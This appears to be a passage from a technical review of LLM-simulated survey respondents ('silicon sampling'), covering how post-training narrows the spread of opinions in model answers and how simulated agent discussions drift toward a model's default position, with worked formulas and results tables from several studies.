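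Other results are more favourable to the models. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports correlations generally above 0.98 between real and simulated averages for age and education groups on two of the outcomes. This is good evidence that the models put those groups in the right order. But a correlation stays the same if every gap between groups doubles or halves, so the researchers also compared the standard deviations of the group averages. Neither statistic measures disagreement within a group, so in the two-group example, moving everyone to +2 or −2 still gives a perfect correlation with the real group means.

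Models may contain more information about how groups differ than their chosen answers show. Doudkin had two models simulate 30 narrow demographic groups and answer a question about 13 life events. When the models ticked boxes, their answers varied between groups for only four of the 13 events with one model and five with the other. When the same models stated a probability for each event, the differences between groups resembled the real ones, with a correlation for a typical event of 0.79 with one model and 0.86 with the other. Doudkin had picked groups that differed widely, so the correlations would probably be lower for an ordinary set of groups.

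### Personas that converge

Xiao and colleagues found both exaggerated gaps and near-unanimity among the same 1,144 personas. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test and judge 131 moral scenarios, both on five-point scales. They also used answers to the personality test from 2,058 Americans.

On that test, seven of the eight models used a narrower range of answers than people did. The effective number of answers was 3.69 for the human participants and between 1.36 and 3.58 for those seven models. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, had the lowest figure. It never answered 2 or 4, and it answered 3 about 84% of the time.

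Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between high and low personas with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It is 1.6 in the two-group example above. It becomes very large if the groups move apart or if the people within each group become nearly identical. Every model that followed the assigned levels closely had a d above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7.

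The researchers compare these figures with gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary human groups, such as men and women. That standard is too strict, because the high and low personas differ by design on the trait that the test measures. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, comparing the top third of people with the bottom third would give a d of about 4. The models that followed their personas best still exceeded 4, and Qwen3-32B's d was more than three times that.

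In the moral scenarios, by contrast, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers, so the personas did not divide into political camps. With Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, the effective number of answers was only 1.2 out of a possible 5, and all 1,144 personas gave the same answer to 17 of the scenarios. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so it is unclear how much of this agreement is wrong. Some scenarios may have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, but unanimity among more than a thousand people of different countries and ideologies would still be surprising.

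The contrast probably arises because a persona's high level of a trait gives the model clear guidance on the personality test, whereas its hobbies, country and politics are only weak clues to how it would judge a moral dilemma. When the description has little influence, the model gives its usual answer. But this explanation doesn't fit CoSER-Llama-8B, which gave the most varied moral answers of any model even though its personality answers had collapsed badly. So a researcher can't assume that a model with enough variety on one set of questions will have enough on another.

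Adding personas did not help much. Xiao and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of human participants whose pattern of answers was close to that of at least one simulated person. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the models and rose only slowly as the number of personas grew from 50 to 1,100. More personas add little if the model keeps giving them the same few patterns of answers.

Most of these models were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The larger Qwen models exaggerated the trait gaps more than the smallest one did, so there is little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem. Ratto's results also show that leading models have trouble with demographic groups, but not whether those models narrow personality or moral judgments in the same way.

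### Do ordinary statistical predictors have the same problem?

Statisticians have long known that predictions vary less than the things they predict. Suppose we predict each person's answer in the two-group example from their group alone, and want to minimize squared error. The best guess is +0.8 for everyone in one group and −0.8 for everyone in the other. These guesses have a standard deviation of 0.8, for a spread ratio of 0.62. With no information, the best guess would be 0 for everyone. Simulated answers might therefore lose spread because people are hard to predict, not because of anything peculiar to language models.

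Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested this with a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave three language models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and had them predict the same person's answers to 14 other questions. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers to those 14 questions, but no examples of how individual people had answered them.

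For comparison, the researchers trained two ordinary statistical models on about 960 respondents at a time and tested them on the rest. A logistic regression used only demographics, while a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, also used the 28 answers.

| Method | Information about each person | Exact answers correct | Average spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Demographics | 47.0% | 0.38 |
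| Random forest | Demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Demographics and 28 answers | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Demographics and 28 answers | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | Demographics and 28 answers | 47.6% | 0.67 |

Two of the language models kept more of the spread than the random forest did, and Gemma3 kept slightly less. The logistic regression's spread was much narrower than any of theirs, and its accuracy was barely above the 46.6% achieved by always guessing the most common answer. Demographics are a weak guide to what an individual Taiwanese voter thinks, so most of the disagreement is within demographic groups.

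The size of the loss also depended on the question. For ratings of how much respondents liked the Democratic Progressive Party, one of Taiwan's main parties, all four methods that had the 28 answers came fairly close to the real spread, with ratios from 0.83 to 1.09. On whether it would be good to have a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, the language models' ratios were 0.32 to 0.46, and the random forest's was 0.20. Ku and colleagues point out that party loyalty ties some opinions closely together, while others depend more on personal judgment. The methods did worst on questions where the other answers were of little help in predicting the response.

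Ku and colleagues conclude that the narrowing results partly from the prediction task. This is a fair correction to the view that only language models narrow the spread of opinion. Anyone who wants to show that language models have a special problem should first check how an ordinary predictor performs with the same information.

But a silicon sample shouldn't be narrow just because the random forest's predictions are. The random forest gives its single best guess for each person, which raises accuracy but reduces spread, as in the previous section. A simulated public should instead draw each persona's answer at random from the answers such people give. In the two-group example, this means choosing +2 for 28% of one group, +1 for 36%, and so on, which restores the full standard deviation of 1.28.

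Drawing answers in this way preserves the spread even when the personas contain very little detail. A model with no information about the respondents could draw from the whole public's distribution, with 15% at each end, 22% at each of −1 and +1, and 26% at 0. It would often be wrong about individuals, but the standard deviation would again be 1.28. A thin persona can therefore excuse mistakes about particular people, but not a simulated public with too little disagreement. The random forest can also report a probability for each answer, so a researcher who wants a realistic population can draw from those probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer each time.

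Silicon sampling already relies on random draws, so if its answers are still too narrow at a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities must be too concentrated on a few answers. The Taiwanese results don't settle how serious this is, because Ku and colleagues asked for predictions, and it is reasonable to answer that request with a best guess. They also supplied the real distribution of answers, which a researcher simulating opinion on a new question won't have. The language models' answers might have been narrower without it.

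A wider spread of answers does not always make a simulation better. Ku and colleagues suggest that language models may be preferable to a random forest when the variety of a population matters more than accuracy about individuals. On the question of whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, two of the language models produced more spread than the real respondents, with ratios of simulated to real spread of 1.24 and 1.12. But the three language models predicted the exact answer on this 11-point scale only 23% of the time on average, while the random forest did so 56% of the time, with a ratio of 0.69. Some of the language models' extra variety came from predicting the wrong answers for individuals.

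The comparison with the random forest doesn't explain why a language model's probabilities would be too concentrated. *Answering the persona, not the person* treats the low diversity of language models' output as a plausible cause of the lost variance in its own data, but cautions that this doesn't show that the training that turns a model into an assistant was responsible.

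## How training after pre-training narrows a model's answers

A language model's probabilities could be too concentrated because of the text it first learned from, or because of the post-training that turned it into an assistant. Researchers can separate these causes when a developer publishes versions of the model from before and after post-training. They call the earlier version the *base model*.

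Pre-training adjusts a model to raise the probability of whichever token came next in real text. If half the writers in some context continue with "agree" and half with "disagree", the best prediction is 50% for each. The training target therefore includes the variety of the text, but the resulting base model can still be one-sided. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a base model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of political survey questions before the researchers had trained it on any such questions.

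### Learning from example answers

The first stage of post-training, *supervised fine-tuning*, continues the same next-token training on example answers written by people or other models. The model learns the distribution of those answers, so if they respond to every contested question with a balanced summary of both sides, the model learns to do the same. If one or two older models wrote all the answers, the new model learns their narrow range.

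*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that this kind of training can instead restore the spread of opinion when the examples are human survey answers.

### Learning from rewards

In the next stage, developers give each answer a number, the *reward*, and adjust the model to raise the average reward. The reward often comes from a *reward model*, which they train to predict which of two answers people prefer. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead.

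If the average reward were all that mattered, the best model would always give the answer with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both trace collapse to this objective. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. The model that achieves the best balance of reward and penalty is

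π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, including any persona, and y is a possible answer. π_ref(y | x) is the probability of that answer before this stage, and π*(y | x) is its probability in the ideal result. The reward is r(x, y), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

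Suppose a model starts at 40% agree, 20% neutral and 40% disagree, and β is 0.5. If the neutral answer has a reward 1 higher than the others, its weight relative to them is multiplied by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. Its weight becomes 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, while the other two stay at 0.4. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives about 18% agree, 65% neutral and 18% disagree.

| Answer with the higher reward | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
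|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Neutral | 18% | 65% | 18% |
| Agree | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| "Agree" for half the personas, "disagree" for the rest | 47% | 6% | 47% |

The rule is the same in every row, and the kind of collapse depends on which answer the reward favours. Favouring "neutral" produces a neutral collapse, and favouring "agree" produces a one-sided collapse. In the last row, the reward favours the typical answer for each persona, which produces a stereotyped split.

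The opinions that receive higher rewards depend on the raters and the reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some demographic groups over those of others. Different reward models also ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on one set of survey questions.

Many developers now use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. But its ideal solution has the same form as that of training with a reward model.

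### Why the penalty does not preserve variety

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with common settings, the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one mostly doesn't protect the old model's variety, even if training works perfectly.

One reason is that an answer's probability depends exponentially on its reward. With a reward advantage of 1 for "neutral" in the example above, a β of 2 gives 35, 29 and 35%, so opinions remain varied. A β of 0.1 gives "neutral" more than 99.9%. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Real training may stop well before that point, so the formula is a better guide to the direction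 of the change than to its size.

The penalty also can't bring back an opinion that has already become rare. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever β is. A minority view that the example answers have reduced from 20% to 1% will therefore stay rare unless it has a higher reward than the majority view.

Training can narrow a model's answers more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually "1", which had been more likely at the start. The ideal solution would have kept the original ratio, so these runs probably lost more variety than the objective required.

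### Typicality bias

Rewards might favour common answers even when no answer is better than another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers prefer familiar, predictable text. They call this *typicality bias* and model it as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. They use the base model's probability, π_ref, as the measure of how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

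π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If all the answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for each, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution. A split of 50, 30 and 20% becomes about 66, 24 and 11% when γ is 2, and 92, 7 and 1% when γ is 5. This is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/γ.

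To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which raters had scored both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Typical text may be clearer, which is a legitimate reason to call it more helpful. The raters were judging an assistant's replies, so the size of the effect on survey opinions is unknown. Typicality bias also can't explain every collapse, since it only strengthens the answers that were already most common. In the 40–20–40 example, a γ of 2 gives 44, 11 and 44%, with fewer neutral answers than before.

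### Which stage loses the most variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety after each stage of post-training for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used embeddings to calculate how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

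| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Training on example answers reduced variety the most in both of the ordinary versions. The reward formula doesn't apply to that stage, so it can't be the whole explanation for narrow answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrowness of the examples. Two older models wrote all of Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. But the comparison is imperfect, because the developers started Instruct from the Think model after its first stage of training. The broader examples then recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost.

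Reinforcement learning on its own hardly reduced variety, but the models trained this way were much less capable, solving 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Think. They were also rewarded mainly for mathematics, code and following instructions, so the result doesn't show what happens when training rewards one opinion over others.

On prompts about contested values, Think's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's. Turning off its reasoning didn't restore any of this variety, so the loss comes from training, not from reasoning before answering. The 78% figure measures variety in text, and variety in opinion may have fallen by a different amount. In a separate test, Think's answers to these prompts still often contradicted each other, which could mean that some disagreement remained even though the wording became more uniform.

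### The loss on the World Values Survey

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured opinions directly, using 10,000 held-out World Values Survey answers from people in 12 countries. The six questions covered the importance of family, women as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. A persona of about 60 words gave each respondent's age, gender, country and religion, and summarised their traditionalism, trust in others and civic involvement.

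Ziaei followed the base model Llama 3.1 70B through the three stages of a post-training recipe called Tulu 3. The last row of the table shows the DPO version after a further round of training on survey answers.

| Stage | Exact answers correct | Spread ratio | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
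| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| DPO version with survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

As with Olmo 3, most of the loss of spread came from training on example answers. The spread ratio halved, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, and the later stages changed little.

The accuracy figures look weaker when compared with simple rules for guessing. Always giving each question's most common answer would be right 52.6% of the time, more often than any of the first four versions. Giving the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any model in the study, with no spread within a country, though this figure uses the test answers themselves.

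The base model's spread wasn't all realistic either. Ziaei ran the models at a temperature of 0, so all the variety came from differences between personas. Using the full survey data, Ziaei estimated that the best possible predictor, which gives the average answer of people who fit each persona, would have a spread ratio of only 0.31. Much of the base model's 1.22 must therefore have come from noise or from responding too strongly to the personas. But its distributions were closer to the human ones than those of any other model in the study, and the example answers made them worse.

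#### Nigeria and the Western countries

The base model's spread was about equally wide in the five Western countries and in the other seven, with ratios of 1.21 and 1.22. After training on example answers, the ratio was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. After survey training, the ratios were 0.76 and 0.33.

In that final model, the five Western countries had ratios from 0.70 (the Netherlands) to 0.87 (Britain), while Nigeria's was 0.11 and Ethiopia's 0.16. The lack of detail in the personas does not fully explain these low ratios, because the best predictor would have had ratios of 0.31 for Nigeria and 0.38 for Ethiopia. The model missed differences between Nigerians that their personas could have revealed. Ziaei suggests that the training data contained less about such countries, but did not measure this. Not every model has the problem, since the gap between the two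 groups of countries was never more than 0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B.

The most extreme case was the question about wife-beating, which the final model answered with "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where it was asked. This was the most common human answer, but the average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei attributes the uniform answers to DPO, which could have reinforced the socially desirable answer. This explanation is doubtful, because Qwen's spread ratio on the same question was still 1.02 after the same kind of survey training.

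#### Training on the survey itself

Ziaei also trained Qwen on the survey in four ways, using 15 other questions.

| Training of Qwen 3.5 9B | Exact answers correct | Spread ratio | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Human answers as examples | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Reward for accuracy | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
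| Reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

In the DPO run, the preferred answer was the respondent's own and the rejected one was a different answer from someone else. Both this training and the training on examples made the overall distributions more accurate but reduced their spread, so "collapse" here refers only to the loss of spread. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), by contrast, survey training raised the average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human 0.10.

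The reward for accuracy barely changed the model, so it's a poor test of whether such rewards cause collapse.

Ziaei designed the last reward to reflect the human distribution. An answer's reward was its share among people in the same country, divided by the share of the most common answer. If people split 50, 30 and 20%, the rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. A model that always gives the most common answer averages 1, while one that reproduces the human split averages only 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76. Ziaei set β to 0.04, so the formula multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by exp(0.4/0.04), or about 22,000. The collapse to 0.21 is the expected result of optimizing this reward, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning must always reduce spread. A reward that compared the whole simulated distribution with the human one would have a different optimum.

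#### Attempts to get the spread back

Ziaei repeated the test at temperatures up to 1.0 for the two models given survey training with DPO. For the larger model, only 3.7% of the answers changed, and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen, 7.1% changed, and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. The distance from the human distributions stayed almost the same.

So these models did put nearly all the probability on one answer per persona. The test can't show whether the other answers can be recovered. If training only sharpened the distribution, as in the typicality formula, sampling at a temperature of γ, which is above 1, would undo it, but Ziaei didn't try that. The test also left out the Tulu versions without survey training, so it is unclear how much of the narrowness in those versions' answers came from the temperature of 0.

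Another attempt, *prior mixing*, sent a random 5% of the questions to Qwen without survey training and the rest to the larger survey-trained model. On held-out data, prior mixing raised the spread ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and lowered the Wasserstein-1 distance from 0.54 to 0.51, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's spread ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

Ziaei concludes that the loss of spread is too fundamental for mixing models to fix. But Qwen's developer had already post-trained it, and its own spread ratio was below 1. Mixing in the Llama base model would have better tested whether the lost variety can be recovered.

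Ziaei also tried two new prompts on GPT-4o. Telling the model to answer as a randomly drawn person who fit the profile raised the spread ratio from 0.61 to 0.68. Asking it for a probability for every option and drawing answers from those probabilities raised the ratio to 1.34, which means the spread was too wide, and accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%.

### Base models have problems of their own

The best evidence for simulating opinion with base models rather than post-trained ones comes from *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026). The study had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 economic survey questions in free text, and a language model then matched the replies to the survey's options. In all three pairs, the base model was closer to the human distributions. The average Wasserstein-1 distance was 0.42 to 0.46 for the base models and 0.57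 to 0.70 for the post-trained versions. Giving every option the same share would have scored 0.58. The post-trained models did badly even though the researchers ran them at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

Differences between groups were about 0.7 times their real size with the base models and about twice their real size with the post-trained ones, so the post-trained populations were closer to a stereotyped split. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the whole distribution of opinion instead of answers as individual people, the post-trained models were generally more accurate. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to erase what a model has learned about public opinion, even when its individual answers are too uniform.

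Base models are also harder to use. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), post-trained models gave more uniform answers than people did, but base models gave many more invalid answers, and the researchers considered the base models' results unreliable.

A simulation can also be inaccurate even when its answers vary about as much as people's. In Ziaei's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a spread ratio of 0.87, much closer to 1 than GPT-4o's 0.58. But its Wasserstein-1 distance from the human answers was 0.89, against 0.59 for GPT-4o, so its answers were distributed less like people's.

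The effect of post-training also depends on how divided the real public is. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on questions from 20 datasets. Their score is 100 for a perfect match with the human distribution and 0 for doing no better than an even split. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but lowered it on those where people were most divided. The researchers estimate that narrower answers lowered the post-trained models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while other effects, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46.

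This comparison probably overstates how well base models represent disagreement. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so their predictions were not much better than an even split, which is nearly right when the public is divided. Hu and colleagues also read the base models' token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state a distribution, so some of the difference in results could come from the difference in method. Outside researchers can't repeat such comparisons on the leading commercial models because the developers don't release the base versions.

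## How discussion pulls agents to the model's own position

Agents in a simulated discussion can lose their initial differences by persuading each other or by drifting back to the *default position*, the opinion the model returns to regardless of the stance it was assigned. Both processes can produce the same narrow distribution of opinions, but drift to the default is not evidence of how people influence each other. Opinion dynamics already has equations for persuasion, and adding one term accounts for the drift.

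### The classical rules

In the examples below, opinions run from −1 (strongly opposed) to +1 (strongly in favour). The DeGroot model's repeated averaging has this formula:

x_i(t+1) = Σ w_ij · x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is agent j's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that agent i gives it. The sum runs over everyone agent i hears, which can include agent i itself. Each listener's weights are never negative and add up to 1. In a connected group, the final consensus is an average of the starting opinions, weighted toward the more influential agents.

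The *Friedkin–Johnsen model* adds *stubbornness*, the weight an agent keeps on its starting opinion:

next opinion = a · neighbours' mean + s · starting opinion

with a + s = 1. Suppose half the agents start at +1 and half at −1, and everyone hears everyone. The neighbours' mean is then 0. If a is 0.7 and s is 0.3, the camps move to +0.3 and −0.3 and stay there. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.3, but the group never reaches consensus, however long it talks.

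In *bounded confidence* models, agents average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) describes these as models in which the network of influence depends on the agents' opinions. If the maximum distance in the example is less than 2, the camps ignore each other and remain at +1 and −1. In a milder variant, *homophily*, agents give distant opinions less weight but still some.

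Under all of these rules, each new opinion is an average of current or starting opinions, so nobody can end up outside the group's starting range.

### Adding a default position

A default position b adds a third term:

next opinion = a · neighbours' mean + s · starting opinion + d · b

where d is the *bias weight* and a + s + d = 1. All the agents have the same b if the same model plays them all.

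The two equal camps again start at +1 and −1, with a = 0.5, s = 0.3, d = 0.2 and b = 0.4. In the first round, the neighbours' mean is 0, so the camp at +1 moves to 0 + 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.38 and the camp at −1 moves to 0 − 0.3 + 0.08 = −0.22. The mean is now 0.08, which raises the camps to 0.42 and −0.18 in the next round. They settle at 0.46 and −0.14. The spread has fallen from 1 to 0.3, as it did without a default position, because in this example the final spread depends only on stubbornness. The default position has moved the centre from 0 to 0.16.

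Without any stubbornness, every agent ends at b. The collapse is neutral if b is near 0 and one-sided if b is far from 0. The table also includes a second starting point, in which three quarters of the agents begin at +1.

| Weights (a, s, d) | b | Final opinions from equal camps | Final opinions if 75% start at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (DeGroot) | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 (Friedkin–Johnsen) | – | 0.30 and −0.30 | 0.65 and 0.05 |
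| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.46 and −0.14 | 0.61 and 0.01 |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the opposing camps start equal in size, agents end in agreement at 0 whether they purely average their opinions or move toward a neutral default position. Only an unequal start distinguishes the two, so researchers who always begin with a balanced group can mistake a neutral default for compromise.

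### Networks of agents

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, compared simulated discussions with the DeGroot model. Groups of 20 agents, played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussed topics such as bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. Each agent started for, against or neutral, and in most runs the prompt told it how much weight to put on its own view. Another model scored the messages from 0 to 1, and in the bitcoin discussions the standard deviation of the scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

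The DeGroot model predicted the speed of this convergence well, but not which opinions the agents would end up with. With final opinions sorted into for, neutral and against, its predictions were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Agents who started in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while those who started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the bias was in favour.

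A small bias weight could explain both results, because it can determine where the agents converge while hardly changing how fast they do. With a = 0.95, d = 0.05 and no stubbornness, the group's distance from b shrinks by only 5% per round, but that leaves just 2% of it after 80 rounds. The agents' disagreement with each other fades only slightly faster than under pure averaging, halving every 2.5 rounds in a network where it would otherwise halve every 3.1.

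*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found a similar pattern by asking models for their opinion directly. The majority stance after a discussion usually matched the model's direct answer, even though the agents had started with different stances and evidence.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz et al., 2026) measured how much each part of the update rule matters, using three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 3 4B) and three topics (climate change, vaccines and gun control). In each run, 30 agents started at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and posted on a random network. The networks had either no particular structure, a few well-connected hubs, or communities with fewer links between them than within them. Before each post, an agent saw up to ten of its neighbours' posts and wrote a short private justification. The prompt repeated the agent's assigned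 stance every time.

The researchers scored each post by its embedding similarity to a statement in favour of the position, minus its similarity to a statement against it. For each model and topic, they fitted eight update rules to 24 runs and tested them on eight other runs.

Adding the bias term reduced the error in the group's predicted mean by 81 to 88% with Llama, depending on the topic, and by 56 to 66% with Qwen. With Gemma, the reduction ranged from 14% on climate change to 85% on vaccines. The bias term also reduced the Wasserstein-1 distance between predicted and observed opinions by up to 66%. Results were similar when 60 Llama agents discussed vaccines instead of 30. Stubbornness and homophily made little difference.

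The fitted weights also favoured the bias over the agent's starting opinion and its neighbours' opinions. The bias had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, while the neighbours' weight ranged from 0.004 to 0.17. The starting opinion's weight was never above 0.04, even though the prompt kept repeating that opinion. The agent's current opinion had a weight of 0.60 to 0.70, but this mostly reflects how finely the researchers divided time. With Llama's weights for gun control, two equal camps at +1 and −1 who all heard each other would collapse to the positive side, ending at about 0.87 and 0.64.

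The bias term made the predicted mean much more accurate, but the error in the predicted variance rose slightly in all nine combinations of model and topic. A common default position therefore explains where average opinion ended up in these populations much better than it explains how much disagreement remained.

Probine and colleagues warn that b could combine the model's opinions with effects of the prompt, the language of the topic and the measurement. All nine fitted values of b were positive, on the side of agreeing with the statement, which could partly reflect agreement bias. The scoring may also have contributed, since it matched human ratings well for posts that strongly accepted human-caused climate change but was noisier for sceptical posts. Until an agent had posted, the researchers scored its prompt instead, so some of the early movement may come from the change from prompts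 to posts.

Rules with no influence from neighbours predicted the test runs nearly as well as the full rule, and in some cases better. The drift may therefore occur during discussion without being caused by it, especially since some populations change their opinions when researchers only survey them repeatedly.

### Conversations between two agents

It is easier to separate the partner's influence from the model's biases when there are only two agents. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents exchange arguments for five rounds about 12 statements, on topics ranging from climate change and abortion to free will and whether pizza is better than sushi. They started each agent at one of five positions from −2 to +2 by giving it a written train of thought supporting that position. They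 ran 25 conversations for every combination of starting positions.

After each round, the researchers asked both agents how far they agreed with the statement and with its negation, and calculated the average answer from the token probabilities. They then removed these questions from the agents' memory so that the measurement would not affect the conversation.

Their model of a change in opinion has four parts:

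change = α · (partner − own) + β₁ · (b − own) + β₂ · (2 − own) + β₃ · (opener's first opinion − own)

The α term is the effect of the partner's opinion. The β₁ term is *topic bias*, the pull towards the default position, and the β₂ term is *agreement bias*, a pull towards "strongly agree". The β₃ term is *anchoring bias*, which pulls only the agent who speaks second towards the first opinion expressed. All four effects can fade as the conversation goes on.

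The design can separate these influences because each leaves a different pattern. Negating the statement changes the sign of b, but "strongly agree" stays at +2. Changing the partner's opinion affects the α term but not the pull to b. The researchers estimated the strength of each influence with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each strength and lets the strengths vary between topics while still sharing information across them.

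In most conversations, the two agents moved to a common position within one or two rounds and changed little afterwards. In all six models, topic bias explained more of the movement than any other single factor. The estimated b was close to the consensus view for scientific questions and closer to 0 for matters of taste. The same model can therefore make opinions converge on one side of the vaccine question but near neutral on classical music.

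Agreement bias was strong in Llama 3.1 8B and negative in Qwen 2.5 7B. Anchoring predicted very little in any model, and in five of the six its estimated effect was a slight shift away from the opener's first opinion.

The partner's influence mattered relatively more in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, where it was about as strong as the topic bias or stronger. This is partly because their biases were weak. It does not show that these agents were easily persuaded, since they changed their opinions less than the others did, and the distance between two Grok agents stayed about the same throughout.

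Brockers and colleagues also tried to move the default position by training the model. They collected messages about climate change from the messaging service Telegram, including some that rejected the scientific consensus, and sorted them into the five levels of agreement. They then trained five copies of the model Mixtral, each on 725 messages from one level. The estimated b rose with the level of agreement in the training messages. When agents were told to strongly disagree that climate change is an important issue, their b was still on the "agree" side with every model in the comparison except the copy trained on strongly disagreeing messages, where it was negative.

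This is stronger evidence for a default position than a good statistical fit would be, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and b moved as expected. The partner's influence also tended to be larger after the training. But the test covered one model and one topic, and each agent's prompt favoured the same opinion as its training.

### Groups that seem to follow the classical rules

The behaviour of some groups can be explained without a default position. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. The agents started at five positions from strongly negative to strongly positive, and in one version the prompt kept each agent's initial opinion in view. The researchers ran the simulation with five models, including GPT-4o mini,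 Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, and used a sentiment classifier to turn the messages into numbers.

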